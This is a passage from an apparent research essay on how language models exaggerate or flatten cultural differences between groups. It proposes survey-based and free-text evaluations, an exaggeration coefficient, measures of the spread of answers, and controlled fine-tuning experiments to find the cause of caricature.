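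A more serious objection is that accurate frequencies could make a model bland. A model that mentioned every subject in proportion to the time people spend on it would talk mostly about sleep and work. But a festival that takes up one day a year may matter more to people than anything they do on the other 364. The residents whom MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues surveyed, for example, most often named buildings and other physical places, a choice unrelated to how common those places are.

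A trait's importance to a culture is separate from how common it is, and a model can learn both. Developers could choose subjects by what residents say matters to them, and use measured frequencies for any claim about how many people do or believe something. When a model mentions a distinctive practice or belief, it can also say how common it is: "About one in ten people in G think this, compared with one in fifty elsewhere." This keeps the distinctive detail without implying that everyone shares it, which is useful because, as Bian and Cimpian point out, people tend to take an unfamiliar general statement as true of nearly everyone in the category. Models can get such percentages wrong, so when evidence is limited, "a minority" is better than an invented number.

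A single reply can't display a distribution. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes several goals a developer might choose instead. In *distributional* pluralism, a model's answers match the population's over many replies. In *Overton* pluralism, a single reply sets out the range of reasonable views. In *steerable* pluralism, the model adopts whichever view the user specifies.

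How a model should use the true shares depends on the request. If many users ask for stories about someone from G, about a tenth of the characters should hold view C, and no single story has to represent the whole country. If a user asks what people in G think, the model can simply give the shares. If a member of G asks for advice, they already have a view, and the model would do better to ask what it is than to guess. A view drawn at random from the true shares would differ from the user's own more often than not, and always assuming A would fail everyone who holds B or C.

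Models can sometimes produce a distribution of answers without further training. Ziaei asked GPT-4o how a group's answers would be distributed on whether wife-beating is ever justifiable, then drew answers from that distribution. This restored the variety lost when GPT-4o answered "never" for everyone. Accuracy for individual respondents fell by 12 points, but some loss is unavoidable when a model stops giving everyone the most common answer.

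### An evaluation that could detect caricature

A test for caricature would compare the model's probabilities for both groups, before and after training, with the true shares on questions left out of training. The table shows four measures for five possible models of G. Distance is the share of answers that would have to change to match G. The last column covers another, hypothetical question, on which 20 per cent of both groups agree with a statement.

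| Model's answers for G (A/B/C, %) | Exaggeration coefficient for C | Distance from G | Two members of G disagree | False gap on the shared question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10, correct on both questions | 0 | 0 points | 54% | 0 points |
| 68/30/2, the answers of not-G | −1 | 8 points | 45% | 0 points |
| 52/30/18, a caricature | 1 | 8 points | 61% | 0 points |
| 100/0/0, only the typical answer | −1.25 | 40 points | 0% | 0 points |
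| 60/30/10, but assumes that G always differs | 0 | 0 points | 54% | 30 points |

The sign of the coefficient distinguishes the caricature from the model that answers as not-G, which distance can't do. The last model looks perfect until researchers ask about something the groups share. The true gap is then zero, and calculating the coefficient would mean dividing by it, so researchers should report the false gap in percentage points.

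Researchers need to measure variety as well as distance, because distance can improve while variety disappears. In Ziaei's experiment with rewards, the Wasserstein distance fell from 1.01 to 0.84 even as the model lost most of its spread. Zhang and colleagues also found that survey fine-tuning raised alignment scores while making answers more uniform. Variety should be measured separately for each country, because the most accurate model in Ziaei's study kept 87 per cent of the human spread for Britain but only 11 per cent for Nigeria. Measuring variety is of little use on questions where people nearly all agree, because a model loses almost nothing by giving everyone the same answer.

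Small gaps make the coefficient unstable, so researchers should add up the errors and the true gaps across many questions before dividing. An error counts as positive when it moves a group away from the comparison group. Researchers should also publish the figures for each subject, since exaggeration on one could cancel understatement on another. If they choose questions for their large gaps, they should measure those gaps with different respondents. Otherwise chance will make the true gaps look too wide, and the model will seem to exaggerate less than it does.

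Survey questions alone wouldn't be enough, because the multiple-choice answers from Jo's model changed but its free writing didn't. Researchers should also compare how often the model's accounts of daily life mention certain customs with how common those customs are known to be. Repeating the whole test with the wrong country named would show how much of any improvement is specific to the country.

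To find the cause of any exaggeration, researchers would need to train at least three copies of the same model on equal numbers of examples. The first would learn from answers selected for distinctiveness, the second from unselected answers to the same questions, and the third from unselected answers to randomly chosen questions. If the coefficient rose above zero only in the first copy, the selection of answers would be responsible. If it also rose in the second but not the third, the choice of questions would be a cause too. A rise in all three would point to fine-tuning itself, or to stereotypes the model had already learned. Researchers could also test an untrained copy with a prompt that warns about stereotypes, to see whether training works better than prompting.
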